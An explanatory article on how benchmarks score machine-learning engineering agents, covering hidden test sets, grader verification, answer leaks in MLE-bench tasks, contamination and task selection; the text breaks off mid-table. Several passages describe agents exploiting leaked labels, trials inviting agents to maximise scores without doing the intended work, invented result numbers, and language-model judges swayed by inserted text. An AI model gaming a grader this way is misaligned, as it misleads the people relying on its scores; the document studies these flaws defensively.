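# Scoring machine-learning engineering agents with external evaluators, and where the scores mislead

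## How an external evaluator scores a machine-learning engineering agent

Machine-learning engineering is the work of turning data into a working model, which includes preparing the data, choosing and training a model, measuring its performance and revising it. A machine-learning engineering agent is an AI system that does this work without step-by-step human direction. It receives a task and access to a computer, writes and runs code for hours, and submits a result. Researchers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring procedure. In most of these benchmarks, the score comes from an external evaluator, a grading procedure that the agent should not be able to control.

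People use the scores for more than ranking products. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) suggested in *MLE-bench* that their benchmark could be used to measure model autonomy under the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. How far a safety assessment can rely on a score depends on what the evaluator measured and under which conditions.

### What the agent does

An agent combines a large language model with a scaffold, the software that connects the model to a computer. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the scaffold as a loop. It gives the model the task and the history of the work, checks the reply for a request to use a tool (running a command, editing a file, searching the web), carries out the request and adds the output to the history. The loop repeats until the agent submits or runs out of time. A run is one complete attempt at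 a task.

Rank and colleagues also published a condensed log of one run. Claude Opus 4.5, working through Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, had ten hours and one H100 GPU (a processor for training models) to make Gemma-3-4B, a small Google language model, better at writing Python functions. The small model initially solved none of 20 test problems. The agent searched the web for example programs, wrote a training script and added a filter to remove training examples that overlapped with the test problems. Its first training attempt, on 203,178 examples, hit a time limit after more than five and a half hours with 38% of the steps done. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again and supplied a missing configuration file, and the small model scored 28.7%. A last round on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees.

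Whether a figure like that will hold for new problems depends on how the data were used. Practitioners divide their examples into training, validation and test data. A model learns from the training data, which usually include the correct answer, or label, for each example. Developers use the validation data to choose between versions of the model. Someone who trains fifty versions and keeps the one with the best validation score has partly selected for luck, so that score tends to be too high. Developers therefore leave the test data alone until the end, then use them to estimate performance on new cases.

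In an agent benchmark, the agent usually sets aside part of the data it receives as a validation set. The score it can compute while working is a development score. The evaluator holds the hidden test set, and the final submission's score on that set is the hidden score. The two scores can differ widely. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) used the same formula to score finished submissions on visible and hidden cases across 21 engineering tasks. Scores were 18 points higher on the cases the agents had been able to see.

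A metric is a rule that turns performance into a number, such as accuracy (the share of correct answers), the average size of a model's errors or, for a program, its running time. A baseline is the score of a reference solution, such as a simple model that comes with the task or a result from a published paper. An accuracy of 84% is poor when nine in ten cases have the same label, because a model that always gives that label reaches 90%.

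### One MLE-bench task from start to score

MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. Chan and colleagues at OpenAI rebuilt each competition so that an agent can enter it offline. Each task includes the competition's description, its dataset, grading code, and a snapshot of Kaggle's leaderboard of human contestants.

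In one of the 75 competitions, contestants identify a dog's breed from a photograph. Kaggle gave the original contestants 10,222 labelled photographs to learn from and tested them on another 10,357. Kaggle often keeps test labels private even after a competition ends, and in those cases Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the public training data. For the dog photographs, they set aside 10% of the labelled examples, or about 1,020. The agent receives those photographs without their labels, along with the remaining labelled ones, roughly 9,200.

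The run begins with instructions to train a model, apply it to the test photographs and save the predictions at a fixed location as a CSV file, a plain table with one row per item. The agent may not label the test items by hand or look at other people's solutions. In the standard setup, it has up to 24 hours on a machine with 36 processor cores, 440 gigabytes of memory and one mid-range GPU. How it uses that time depends heavily on the scaffold. AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions, keeps prompting the model to improve on its candidate solutions until time runs out or it has produced 500 of them. Two general-purpose scaffolds often let the model stop early, sometimes within the first few minutes.

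During the run, the agent may send its file to a validation server as often as it likes. The server confirms that the file is well formed or returns an error message, but it gives no score. Many Kaggle competitions, by contrast, let human contestants submit up to five times a day and score each submission on a public leaderboard. An MLE-bench agent has to estimate its own performance from the labelled photographs, and it cannot use the server to tune its model towards the hidden labels. The models of 2024 struggled even to get the format right. With AIDE, OpenAI's o1-preview produced a valid file in 82.8% of runs and GPT-4o in 54.9%. Chan and colleagues found that agents did not always use the server, even though their instructions encouraged it.

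When the run ends, grading code outside the agent's working environment reads the submission file, compares the predictions with the hidden labels and computes the competition's own metric. It then finds where that score would have ranked on a snapshot of the human leaderboard. Chan and colleagues took the snapshots between May and August 2024 and used Kaggle's private leaderboard because they saw that contestants' submissions sometimes overfitted to the public one. A high enough rank earns a bronze, silver or gold medal, with thresholds that depend on the number of teams. An agent's headline result is its medal rate, the share of its runs that would have earned at least bronze. A run that leaves no valid file counts as a failure.

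The same file always receives the same score, so grading adds no randomness, but the agents vary a good deal from run to run. The code repository for the paper *MLE-Bench* therefore recommends at least three runs per competition. One pass over all 75 tasks takes up to 1,800 GPU-hours, so a proper evaluation requires a lot of compute.

In the original experiments, the best agent, o1-preview with the AIDE scaffold, had a medal rate of 16.9%. GPT-4o reached 8.7% with AIDE, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB, so the score depends on the scaffold as well as the model. Agents have improved greatly since then. By February 2026, the leaderboard in the *MLE-Bench* repository listed an agent at 77.8%, but flagged it for known leakage of test labels, which affects several of the tasks. The best entries without that flag scored 61.3%.

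An agent's medal is an estimate of how its submission would have done against human competitors. The human scores come from Kaggle's test sets, but many of the agents' scores come from the rebuilt ones. Chan and colleagues checked that example submissions scored similarly on both, so the comparison is reasonable on average but less certain for any single competition. Agents can also use methods that did not exist when some of the competitions took place.

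### How the evaluator changes with the artifact

An agent's artifact is what it submits for grading. A file of predictions is the simplest kind, because the evaluator can compare it with an answer key without running the agent's code. Most tasks in the earliest benchmark of this type, *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023), work that way. *MLAgentBench* has 13 tasks, each with a description, starter files and an evaluator, and counts a run as a success if it improves on the starter code's baseline by at least 10%.

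An evaluator cannot determine from predictions for one set of inputs how the underlying model would handle other inputs or how much computing it needs, but it can test both by running the agent's code. *MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) uses seven competitions from machine-learning conferences, on open problems such as making a trained model forget part of its data. The agent writes a method inside one folder of a prepared codebase and cannot change the evaluation scripts. The benchmark software saves a snapshot after every change, picks the one with the best development score, and runs it on the hidden test set within fixed limits on time and memory. Scores are scaled so that the baseline is 0 and the best human entry is 100. The strongest agent in April 2025 averaged 9.3.

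When the artifact is a trained model, the evaluator loads it and gives it new inputs. PostTrainBench (March 2026), the source of the run log above, works this way. The agent receives one of four small language models and has ten hours to train it for one of seven tests, in subjects from arithmetic to health advice. Rank and colleagues keep the wording of the test prompts fixed so that a higher score has to come from training rather than better prompting. A program can check the answers on five of the tests. On the other two, creative writing and health advice, the language model GPT-5-mini judges the responses.

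The best agent in the March paper averaged 23.2%, while the versions of the same small models that their developers had trained to follow instructions averaged 51.1%. Those figures are already dated. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported that, on one of the four models, an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5% and the developer's version 44.8%.

Evaluators of programs usually check that the output is correct before they measure speed, because a program that returns wrong answers can be made arbitrarily fast. OWE-Bench, from November 2026, has 26 long tasks in software, machine learning, physical engineering and scientific computing. In several of them, the agent has to make code faster. A verifier, separate from the agent's workspace and without network access, first tests a frozen copy of the submission on hidden cases. Speed counts towards the score only if the output is correct.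 Speed also depends on the machine, so Cole and colleagues confirmed for each task that the unchanged starting solution received its expected score on the specified hardware. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 54.6% on a scale from the starting solution to an estimate of what current technology can achieve.

*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, August 2026) separates the agent's work from the evaluator less sharply. It uses 48 research papers with public code. The agent receives a paper with its code, data and published result, and has to beat that result. The grading script calls an evaluation function in the agent's own solution and computes the percentage improvement. Because the agent can write that function, the benchmark also checks the code, training logs and saved models to catch invented numbers.

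RE-Bench has the most direct human comparison of the benchmarks in this group. The evaluation organisation METR released it in November 2024 with seven research-engineering environments, where agents do tasks such as writing fast GPU code. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026), a survey, reports that 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at the same tasks.

Some agents submit a written research report, which has no answer key, so human experts or language models judge it, often using a rubric that lists what the work should contain. The survey describes one such evaluation from the AstaBench suite, in which the judge checks the report, code and output files against a list of required research steps. Cole and colleagues excluded language-model judges from OWE-Bench because such judges can favour their own outputs, miss mistakes in code and be swayed by text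 inserted to influence them.

### What a score can support

A single score can serve as evidence for four claims. The artifact claim is that this submission performs this well on unseen data of the same kind. The agent claim is that an agent with a stated budget succeeds at a given rate, or more often than another agent. The method claim is that a change the agent made is a better method, which is a research finding. The capability claim, the broadest, is that agents can do some of the work of machine-learning engineers or researchers.

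In a hypothetical example, an agent starts with an image classifier that has an accuracy of 83.2%, works for a day and submits a new one. The external evaluator scores the new classifier at 84.1% on a hidden test set.

This is direct evidence for the artifact claim, and its strength depends mostly on the size of the test set. With 1,000 test images, the new classifier gets 841 right and the old one 832. Suppose that only the new one is right on 54 images and only the old one is right on 45. If the two classifiers were equally good, each of those 99 images would be like a coin toss, and 99 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about four times in ten. With 10,000 images and the same proportions, the split is 540 to 450, and a fair coin would give one at least that uneven only about once in 200 sets of 990 tosses. The claim also requires that the hidden labels did not reach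 the agent and that the test images resemble the data on which the classifier will be used.

The same result is weak evidence about the agent. It shows that the agent can produce such a classifier, but not how often. Estimating a success rate requires repeated runs, preferably on many tasks, with the failures counted and the time, hardware and cost stated. The number of runs from which the reported one was chosen also matters. In MLRC-Bench, Zhang and colleagues ran most configurations eight times and reported the best attempt, which is a legitimate measure but a different one from the average run. Benchmarks also define success differently. An improvement from 83.2% to 84.1% counts as a success in DeltaML-Bench, where any gain over the baseline gives a positive score (here about 1.1%), but as a failure under MLAgentBench's 10% rule.

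The 0.9-point gain is little evidence for the method claim until someone finds out what caused it. Over a day the agent may have changed the model's design, trained it for longer, cleaned the data and tried several random starting points. To credit the new design, a researcher would have to give the old classifier the same training time and tuning, repeat both several times, and test the design change alone and on other datasets. DeltaML-Bench takes its baseline from the original publication, so part of a small gain could come from differences between the paper's setup and the agent's. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that carry out research, lists a weak baseline, an irreproducible run and a result picked from many attempts among the reasons a finished task may not amount to a discovery. Even a real improvement may not be new, and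 a test-set score cannot show whether it is, because it contains no information about earlier work.

A single classifier gives less support to the capability claim than to the others. Supporting that claim requires tasks that represent the work in question and a comparison with people who had similar time and tools. Chan and colleagues point out that Kaggle competitions come with a clear problem, clean data and a fixed metric, whereas in real research finding the right data and metric is often part of the job. Task selection can also make agents look less capable. Cole and colleagues rejected tasks on which a leading agent already did well, and they caution that low scores on OWE-Bench partly reflect this choice.

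A model's familiarity with a task also makes scores harder to interpret. In MLAgentBench, Huang and colleagues measured success rates from 100% on a long-established house-price dataset down to 0% on some recent Kaggle competitions. The models may have seen the older task in their training data, but the newer competitions may also be harder, and we cannot tell these explanations apart from the success rates alone.

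A result from PostTrainBench shows how easily a correct claim about an artifact can be mistaken for a claim about the agent's capability. An agent trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of function calling, which means issuing correctly formatted commands to other software. Google's instruction-trained version of the model scores 67%. The agent's model is better at this test, but Google was building a general-purpose assistant, while the agent trained for this test alone. Rank and colleagues read the result as evidence of early ability on narrow targets.

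The October 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues offers a related way to grade what an evaluation can support, with five levels of claim:

1. Surface plausibility: the output looks right.
2. Task correctness: the output passes defined checks on defined inputs.
3. Process-grounded competence: checked records of the work explain how the system reached its result.
4. Calibrated performance: the results have a tested relation to human judgments, human performance or practical benefit.
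5. Scientific contribution: the work advances its field, by the standards of that field.

The survey places most of its selected works at the level of task correctness, including MLE-bench, whose result it ties to the stated environment, resources and number of attempts. It places RE-Bench at the fourth level because that benchmark includes a controlled comparison with experts. Zhang and colleagues treat scientific contribution as a direction for future evaluations, and they describe the levels as a guide to interpretation, not a validated measuring scale.

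## Choosing tasks and building the hidden test

To prepare a task, benchmark authors choose a problem, split its data into a part for the agent and a hidden part, write the grading code, and test that code on submissions whose correct score they already know. A mistake at any step affects every agent that later attempts the task, including agents that follow all the rules.

### Selecting tasks

MLE-bench began with the 5,673 completed competitions in Meta Kaggle, a public dataset about Kaggle's contests. Chan and colleagues removed the Community Competitions, which Kaggle vets less strictly, leaving 586. They screened these by hand and kept 75, each checked by at least two machine-learning engineers. They set aside seven more for people who want to develop an agent without tuning it to the benchmark.

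Many of the nine criteria for choosing competitions are practical. The competition must be over, its metric must run on a local machine, its licence must allow reuse, and the agent must not need data from other websites. Other criteria concern the work itself. Winning a medal must require modern machine-learning engineering, and the description must be complete enough to solve the task without reading Kaggle's discussion forum.

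Two of the criteria affect how far a score can be trusted. Chan and colleagues avoided datasets widely used outside Kaggle, such as the handwritten digits of MNIST, because a language model is especially likely to have seen them. They also required the training and test data to come from the same distribution, so that the two differ only by chance. Without that condition, a slice of the training data could not stand in for a test set that Kaggle keeps private. The benchmark therefore leaves out competitions in which the test data come from a different distribution, although such differences are a common reason why models fail in use.

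The engineers also estimated how long an experienced colleague would need to produce a sensible solution, not counting model training time. They rated 22 competitions as low complexity (under two hours), 38 as medium (two to ten hours) and 15 as high. The low-complexity competitions make up MLE-bench Lite, which is meant for developers who cannot afford to run the full set.

Domain experts wrote the OWE-Bench tasks from scratch rather than taking them from contests. Each expert first had to state which public work already existed, what engineering would remain after adapting it, and how a program could verify the result. About 400 tasks passed the automated checks, and Cole and colleagues accepted 26 of them, each with the approval of three human reviewers.

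### Splitting the data

As in the dog-breed example, Chan and colleagues usually made the hidden test from 10% of the public training data. For a competition on New York taxi fares, which has 55.4 million labelled rides, that would have been 5.5 million, so they set aside 9,914 instead, the size of Kaggle's own test. A competition on finding ink in scans of ancient scrolls has only three labelled samples, and they moved one of them to the test. For a few competitions, including two on abusive comments, they could keep the original split because Kaggle had released the private labels.

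A random slice is a fair test only if the rows are unrelated. Medical datasets often contain several scans of each patient. If some of a patient's scans are in the training data and others are in the test, a model can do well by recognising the patient, and its score will overstate how well it works on new patients. For a lung disease competition, Chan and colleagues therefore kept all of a patient's data on one side of the split. For a competition to predict purchases at the clothing chain H&M, they hid the last seven days of transactions, because a real forecast can't use future sales.

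Rebuilding the test set leaves agents with less training data than the human contestants had. The reduction is usually 10%, but it is 50% in a competition on whale calls, where four days of labelled recordings had to supply both the training and test sets. A more serious side effect is that the answers to most of MLE-bench are on the public internet, because the hidden labels come from files that Kaggle published as training data.

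Authors who create their own data can choose how far the hidden cases differ from the visible ones. Cole and colleagues found that this choice strongly affects how much a development score overstates the hidden one. The gap averaged 10.6 points on tasks where both kinds of case came from the same source, 20.9 where the visible cases came with their answers, and 23.8 where the hidden cases differed by design. In one task of the last kind, the agent builds a detector for worn bearings that uses a machine's vibrations, and the hidden cases come from machines the agent has no data on. Every submission scored perfectly on the development data, but the average hidden score was 33%.

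A random split is enough to support an artifact claim about more data of the same kind, but someone who plans to install the bearing detector in another factory needs the harder test.

### Writing the grader and checking it

The grading code has to compute the metric exactly as the task description defines it, because small differences can change which submission wins. In one MLE-bench task, agents predict the strength of the magnetic interaction between pairs of atoms. The metric is the logarithm of the average error for each type of pair, averaged across the types, and a lower score is better.

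Suppose there are two types with equally many pairs, and a submission has average errors of 1 and 0.1. Its score is −1.15. Halving either error improves the score to −1.50. If a grader mistakenly averaged over all pairs first, halving the smaller error would only reduce the overall error from 0.55 to 0.525, and the improvement would almost disappear.

Authors can catch such mistakes by grading submissions whose correct scores they already know. According to the atom task's description, perfect predictions score about −20.72, because the metric treats any average error below one billionth as one billionth. If the grader returns a different score for the correct answers, it has a bug. Chan and colleagues graded both the example submissions and gold-medal submissions, and the results were consistent with the human leaderboard.

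Cole and colleagues also checked the bottom of OWE-Bench's scale, where a missing or invalid submission must receive the lowest possible score.

These checks test the grader, but they cannot find an answer left in the agent's input files. A correct grader gives full marks to an agent that copies such an answer. Cole and colleagues therefore ran a second kind of trial, in which they told agents to get the highest score they could without doing the intended engineering. In some of these trials, the agents could read the verifier's source code.

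### The known faults in MLE-bench

MLE-bench's maintainers keep a public list of faults, which covers 11 of the 75 competitions. Three are listed only because the human scores are so close together that a tiny improvement can win a medal. Another four were prepared incorrectly. In a speech-recognition task, the preparation script produces a much wider range of test labels than it should and puts recordings of the same speakers in both the training and the test data. One of the atom task's data files is missing some test molecules, a chest X-ray task's sample submission is missing columns, and a neutrino task's files fail an integrity check.

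The remaining four reveal answers:

| Task | What the agent has to predict | What gives the answer away | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Acts of Pizza | whether a request for a free pizza succeeded | a field with the giver's username | low |
| Multi-modal gesture recognition | which gestures a person makes in a recording | data files that contain the test labels | medium |
| HuBMAP kidney segmentation | where certain structures lie in images of kidney tissue | a file that accompanies each test image | medium |
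| Smartphone positioning (2022) | where a phone was, from its satellite signals | log files in the test folders | high |

The maintainers say that a perfect score is trivial to get on the pizza and smartphone tasks, and a near-perfect score is trivial to get on the kidney task. They want to drop the pizza task.

All four test sets came from the original training data, which may explain the leftover files. A contest organiser supplies training items with answers and reference measurements but removes these from the test items. Anyone who turns a training item into a test item has to find and delete every trace of the answer, including traces in files that the task description barely mentions.

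Leaks in four of the 75 tasks can raise an agent's medal rate by at most 5.3 percentage points. In the Lite set, where one of the 22 tasks leaks, the limit is 4.5 points. Both limits assume the agent would otherwise win no medals on the leaking tasks. An agent that wins medals on 60% of tasks without using leaks would, on average, win 2.4 of the four anyway, so the leaks would add 1.6 medals, or 2.1 points.

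The known leaks therefore cannot account for most of the 16-point gap between the flagged leader and the best unflagged agents on the February 2026 leaderboard, unless there are more leaks that nobody has listed. The known leaks could easily reorder entries with close scores. A second flagged agent, LoongFlow, led the best unflagged agents by only 1.3 points, or one task.

The flag also depends on developers reporting that their agent used a leak, and an agent can use one without anybody noticing. For example, a model trained on every column of the pizza data will learn by itself that the giver's username predicts success. Agents that deliberately exploit a leak are a separate problem, which involves auditing runs.

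Such faults are common even among people who build tests professionally. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than a decade of contests at Kaggle, where they work. In a contest to find artificial signals in radio-telescope data, the organisers had processed the files one class at a time, so contestants could read the answers from the files' timestamps. The same contest had a second leak because the code that created the artificial signals used less precise numbers than the code for the background, which left a tiny difference in the averages. In other contests, the answers leaked through the order of the rows, the size of a file or a circle that a doctor had drawn around a suspicious patch of skin. The radio-telescope contest is one of the 75 in MLE-bench, although the maintainers do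 not list it as leaking.

Thousands of Kaggle contestants look for leaks and often discuss them in public. Far fewer people read an agent benchmark's files, so some of its leaks may last longer.

The maintainers have postponed the repairs because developers had already submitted results, and correcting a task now would leave the leaderboard with old and new scores from different tests. They announced a second version that would contain all the fixes, with a leaderboard column to distinguish the two versions. They asked developers to keep the faulty competitions in their totals until then, which keeps the entries comparable but leaves all of them slightly wrong.

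The second version does not appear to have come out. In October 2026, *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) still described MLE-bench as the original 75 competitions and reported that its leaderboard had stopped taking new submissions.

### Contamination and the 2024 tests

Contamination means that a task's data or solutions were in the language model's training data. For a Kaggle competition, the model may have seen the labels, the winning code, or forum posts where the winners explain their approach. In early experiments, Chan and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, could produce the next several rows of the dataset from a famous beginners' competition on who survived the Titanic.

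MLE-bench's ban on labelling test items by hand deals with the simplest case, in which an agent recites labels from memory. Copied code is fairly easy to find. Chan and colleagues compared each medal-winning submission with the 50 top public notebooks for that competition and found none that shared more than 60% of its code fingerprints with a notebook. Remembered strategies are harder to detect, because an agent that remembers which type of model won, and which trick gave the winners their last improvement, can write entirely new code and still skip most of the search.

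They looked for this effect in two ways. The first was to measure how familiar GPT-4o was with each competition. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it, and these probabilities tend to be higher for text from its training data. For each competition, they averaged the probabilities that GPT-4o's base model gave to the competition page and the five most popular forum posts, which are typically by the winners. Then they compared this average with GPT-4o's score. If memory helped, GPT-4o should have scored higher on more familiar competitions, but they found no correlation.

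This is weak evidence on its own. A model gives high probabilities to simple, conventional prose even when it has never seen the text. Well-known competitions may also be harder, which could hide a benefit from having memorized them. Few outsiders can repeat the test on a commercial model, because it requires the base model and its probabilities.

For the second test, they rewrote the descriptions of all 75 competitions to make them harder to recognise. They removed the competitions' names, every reference to Kaggle and any text the task did not require. GPT-4o with AIDE won medals in 8.5% of runs with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones.

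The figures are close, but the experiment could not have detected a modest effect. The standard errors were 0.6 and 1.0 points, giving a 95% interval of roughly −2.2 to +2.4 for the difference, so recognition could account for two of the 8.5 points. The disguise was also incomplete. The published example of a rewritten description, for the atom task, keeps the original file and column names, including "scalar_coupling_constant", and a model that had read the forum could recognise the competition from these alone.

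Chan and colleagues concluded that contamination had little effect on their results, but they made no guarantee for later models. It could affect those models more because they have trained on newer data, which may include discussions of the benchmark, and are better able to use what they remember. GPT-4o often failed to produce a valid file, and a model that struggles to get any code working probably gains little from remembering a winning solution.

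### Newer models

Most of the evidence since 2024 is about other kinds of test, but it points towards more contamination. Sculley and colleagues wrote in 2025 that every major language model they had tried had learned the contents of standard Kaggle test datasets in detail, but they gave no figures. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI called a test of software repairs that it had released in August 2024 "increasingly contaminated" and recommended a replacement.

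*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) has the most direct measurements of whether models saw test questions in training. The researchers gave four base models a few solved examples and one test question, and let each model continue writing after its answer. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Those questions were not in the input, so the models must have learned them in training.

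Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, an older set of programming problems, in one case including the original typo. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. When the researchers marked every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. This correction is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. But the researchers counted only exact reproductions, so they missed any question a model had learned in different wording.

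None of the 20 benchmarks is a Kaggle competition, but the size of the difference between models of the same generation carries over. A developer who has a clean result for one model has learned very little about the next.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also examines agents on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks whose hidden tests contain some requirements that are missing from the instructions. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated such a requirement while working on 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor Kimi K3 did so on one. When asked to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, for example, K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges from the hidden test. General knowledge could partly explain that example, since textbooks give standard vocal ranges, but the difference between the two models is harder to explain that way.

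Another experiment in the paper goes further than rewriting the task descriptions. It compares 89 software tasks from a familiar benchmark with modified copies that have slightly different requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the originals and 68.0% of the modified tasks, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. A memorised solution still works when only the wording changes, but not when the requirements change. Part of the drop may be because the modified tasks are harder. To learn much about contamination from a similar test on MLE-bench, evaluators would need to make comparable changes to a task's data or target.

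*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compared the code of an agent called Malena with 1,350 human solutions to 30 MLE-bench competitions. At every reported point of the similarity distribution, Malena's code resembled the human solutions less than they resembled each other.

That makes wholesale copying unlikely, but the comparison is less demanding than it sounds. Only about 62,000 of the 924,750 pairs compare two solutions to the same competition. The rest compare solutions to different problems, which would have little in common whoever wrote them. Like the earlier plagiarism check, it measures similarity in code, not in ideas.

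*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies which concluded that no method of detecting contamination is consistently reliable across types of contamination, stages of training and levels of access to the model.

*AgentGA* (2026), which tests an agent on public Kaggle competitions, asks readers to treat its scores as the performance of a system that includes whatever its language model already knew, not as a measure of solving each task from scratch. It points out that comparisons between two scaffolds are safer when both use the same model, since both start with the same prior exposure to the tasks. Comparisons between different models lack this protection, and even with the same model, one scaffold may be better than the other at drawing out what the model remembers.

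### Fresh and private tasks

Because contamination is so hard to detect, the alternative is to design tests that make it impossible. Sculley and colleagues argue that evaluators should treat a test as leaked once they put it online or send it to a model over the internet. They recommend tests whose answers do not exist while the models are in training, citing Kaggle contests as examples.

In one competition, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins that laboratories had not yet studied, and the organisers graded the entries months later against newly published findings. In another, the organisers froze the submitted programs for three months, then tested them on software problems reported in the meantime. For a mathematics contest, an international team wrote new problems.

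Kaggle has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning does not depend on that interest. A larger problem is that a test of this kind is fresh only once. The protein contest ended in 2023, and in 2026 it is one of the target tasks in a benchmark by Jin and colleagues, with its winning solutions already public. A benchmark needs new tasks all the time to stay fresh, so one year's scores are not directly comparable with the next year's. Sculley and colleagues accept this and would give up reproducibility for robustness.

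An agent benchmark can protect its labels better than a list of questions can. The agent reads the task description and the test inputs, so these pass through the servers of the company that runs the model, but the labels can stay with the grader. OWE-Bench relies on this separation and on new tasks. But Cole and colleagues have published the tasks and the records of the agents' runs, so later models may train on them. Every file carries a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that keeps the material out of training data only if developers filter for it.

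### Web search and ready-made knowledge

Even if a competition was not in a model's training data, the scaffold can still supply a solution. Many recent agents search the web while they work, or come with a knowledge base their developers compiled from Kaggle discussions and public code. MLE-bench forbids agents from viewing other people's solutions and asks developers to report internet access and any solutions in the agent's prompts, but its graders receive only a file of predictions.

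Jin and colleagues reviewed developers' practices and found that developers do not report restricting agents' web searches to material about other tasks. Descriptions of knowledge bases also typically do not say whether the developers removed the benchmark's own competitions. One of the systems they name is MLEvolve, which shares first place among the unflagged entries on the MLE-bench leaderboard. Readers cannot rule out that MLEvolve's knowledge base contains solutions to the test tasks, though the review does not show that it does.

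Some developers exclude the benchmark's competitions by name, but this can fail because Kaggle often runs a contest again the following year. For example, the second contest in a series on olympiad mathematics builds on the first, and one of its gold-medal notebooks reuses code from the first contest's winner. If the first contest is the test task and developers exclude only that name, the notebook from the second still contains code from the winner.

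As a remedy, Jin and colleagues propose a fixed list of permitted sources. Their benchmark, MLE-InsightBench, has 160 competitions in 12 subject areas, with one competition in each area used as a test task. An agent may learn from the other 148, which exclude any competition that a test task could have influenced, such as a later edition of it. The agent is then in a position like that of an engineer who has experience with similar problems and faces a new one.

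Within these limits, a second agent read the source competitions and wrote advice on what had worked in them. With this advice, the agent under test raised its average normalised score on the 12 test tasks by 124%. A comparison between two agents can therefore depend largely on what their developers gave them to read, and a report that leaves this out is incomplete even when nothing has leaked. The fixed list does not limit what the language model learned in training. The test tasks are public competitions, several of them from 2025, and a recent model's training data may include their winning solutions.

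OWE-Bench lets agents search and read pages from a web snapshot dated 1 October 2026, before the tasks came out, and gives them no other network access. To test whether newer material got through, Cole and colleagues looked for 1,100 items created after the cutoffs they had set, and the snapshot service returned none of them. In a separate audit of 600 search sessions, four returned something that was too new or that the researchers could not date.

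They also had a model predict 150 events that people had bet on and whose outcomes were already known. The model did no better than the cutoff date's betting odds when it used the snapshot, but it beat them with an ordinary filter on publication dates, which suggests that pages with old dates contained later information. Many search tools offer only that kind of filter.

Web search made no measurable difference to scores on these tasks. Five models ran all 26 tasks with and without it, and the average reward, on a scale with a ceiling of 1, differed by 0.003 (95% interval −0.011 to 0.018). Few agents had searched, so Cole and colleagues told two of the models to research earlier work first. They did so in 79 of 80 runs, and the scores still did not change. Most of the ideas that agents used from the web also appeared in runs of the same model without web access.

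The contrast with the 124% gain probably comes more from the tasks than from search itself. Kaggle competitions closely resemble others whose winning solutions are published. Cole and colleagues accepted a task only if it still needed a lot of engineering after someone had adapted the public work. Their result doesn't show that web access is harmless on MLE-bench, where an agent can find the solutions by searching. A dated snapshot of the web would help there only if its cutoff came before each competition ended, and for older competitions this would also remove years of documentation for the software the agent uses.

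### Selecting tasks for difficulty

The choice of tasks can change a result as much as a leak can. Weco AI, which developed the AIDE scaffold, reported in 2024 that AIDE beat more than half of the human competitors on the company's own selection of Kaggle contests. Chan and colleagues found that the models available at that time would have beaten the median competitor on only about 10% of MLE-bench tasks. They attribute the difference to their selection of harder tasks. Each figure is valid for its own set of tasks, but not for Kaggle competitions in general.

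People judged the difficulty of the tasks in MLE-bench, whereas Cole and colleagues measured it for OWE-Bench by running a leading agent three times on each candidate task. They rejected a task in its current form if the agent's average score got two-thirds of the way from the baseline to the estimated ceiling. This keeps a benchmark useful for longer, because a task that every agent solves cannot be used to compare them.

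The rule lowers the scores and also implies a rough maximum for them. The screening used four models: GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. If every model had to stay below two-thirds on every task, none of the four could average much more than 67% on the finished benchmark, however good it was at engineering in general. Their actual averages were between 29% and 44%. An average of 44% doesn't show that an agent fails at more than half of engineering work, because the rule excluded tasks that these models did well on.

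Screening can also distort the ranking, because it removes tasks on which the screening models do well but keeps tasks that happen to suit other models. Cole and colleagues used four models from two companies to reduce this bias. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, was not one of them, which could explain some of its 10-point advantage over GPT-6 Astra. But its close relative Fable 5.1 was, so the screening may also have removed some of Fable 5.2's best tasks. Scores on the rejected tasks would show which effect was larger, but the leaderboard covers only the 26 tasks that passed.

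## Turning a raw metric into a comparable score

A working grader produces a number in the task's own units, such as the share of dog photographs a model identifies correctly, the average error in dollars of its taxi-fare predictions, or the seconds a program takes to run. Averaging these numbers across tasks would be meaningless, because a higher number is better for accuracy but worse for errors and run times, and switching from dollars to cents would multiply one task's influence by 100. Chan and colleagues report the raw scores for MLE-bench, but they need another rule to combine 75 competitions into one result.

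Most benchmarks use one of four rules. They award medals, compute the percentage improvement over a baseline, place the score on a scale from a baseline to a ceiling, or measure how much of the gap to the best human entry the agent closed. The table applies all four to the earlier image classifier, which improved from 83.2% to 84.1%. The ceilings, the best human entry and the medal line are invented.

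| Rule | Reference point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Medal | bronze line at 84.0% | bronze |
| Percentage improvement in accuracy | baseline of 83.2% correct | 1.1% |
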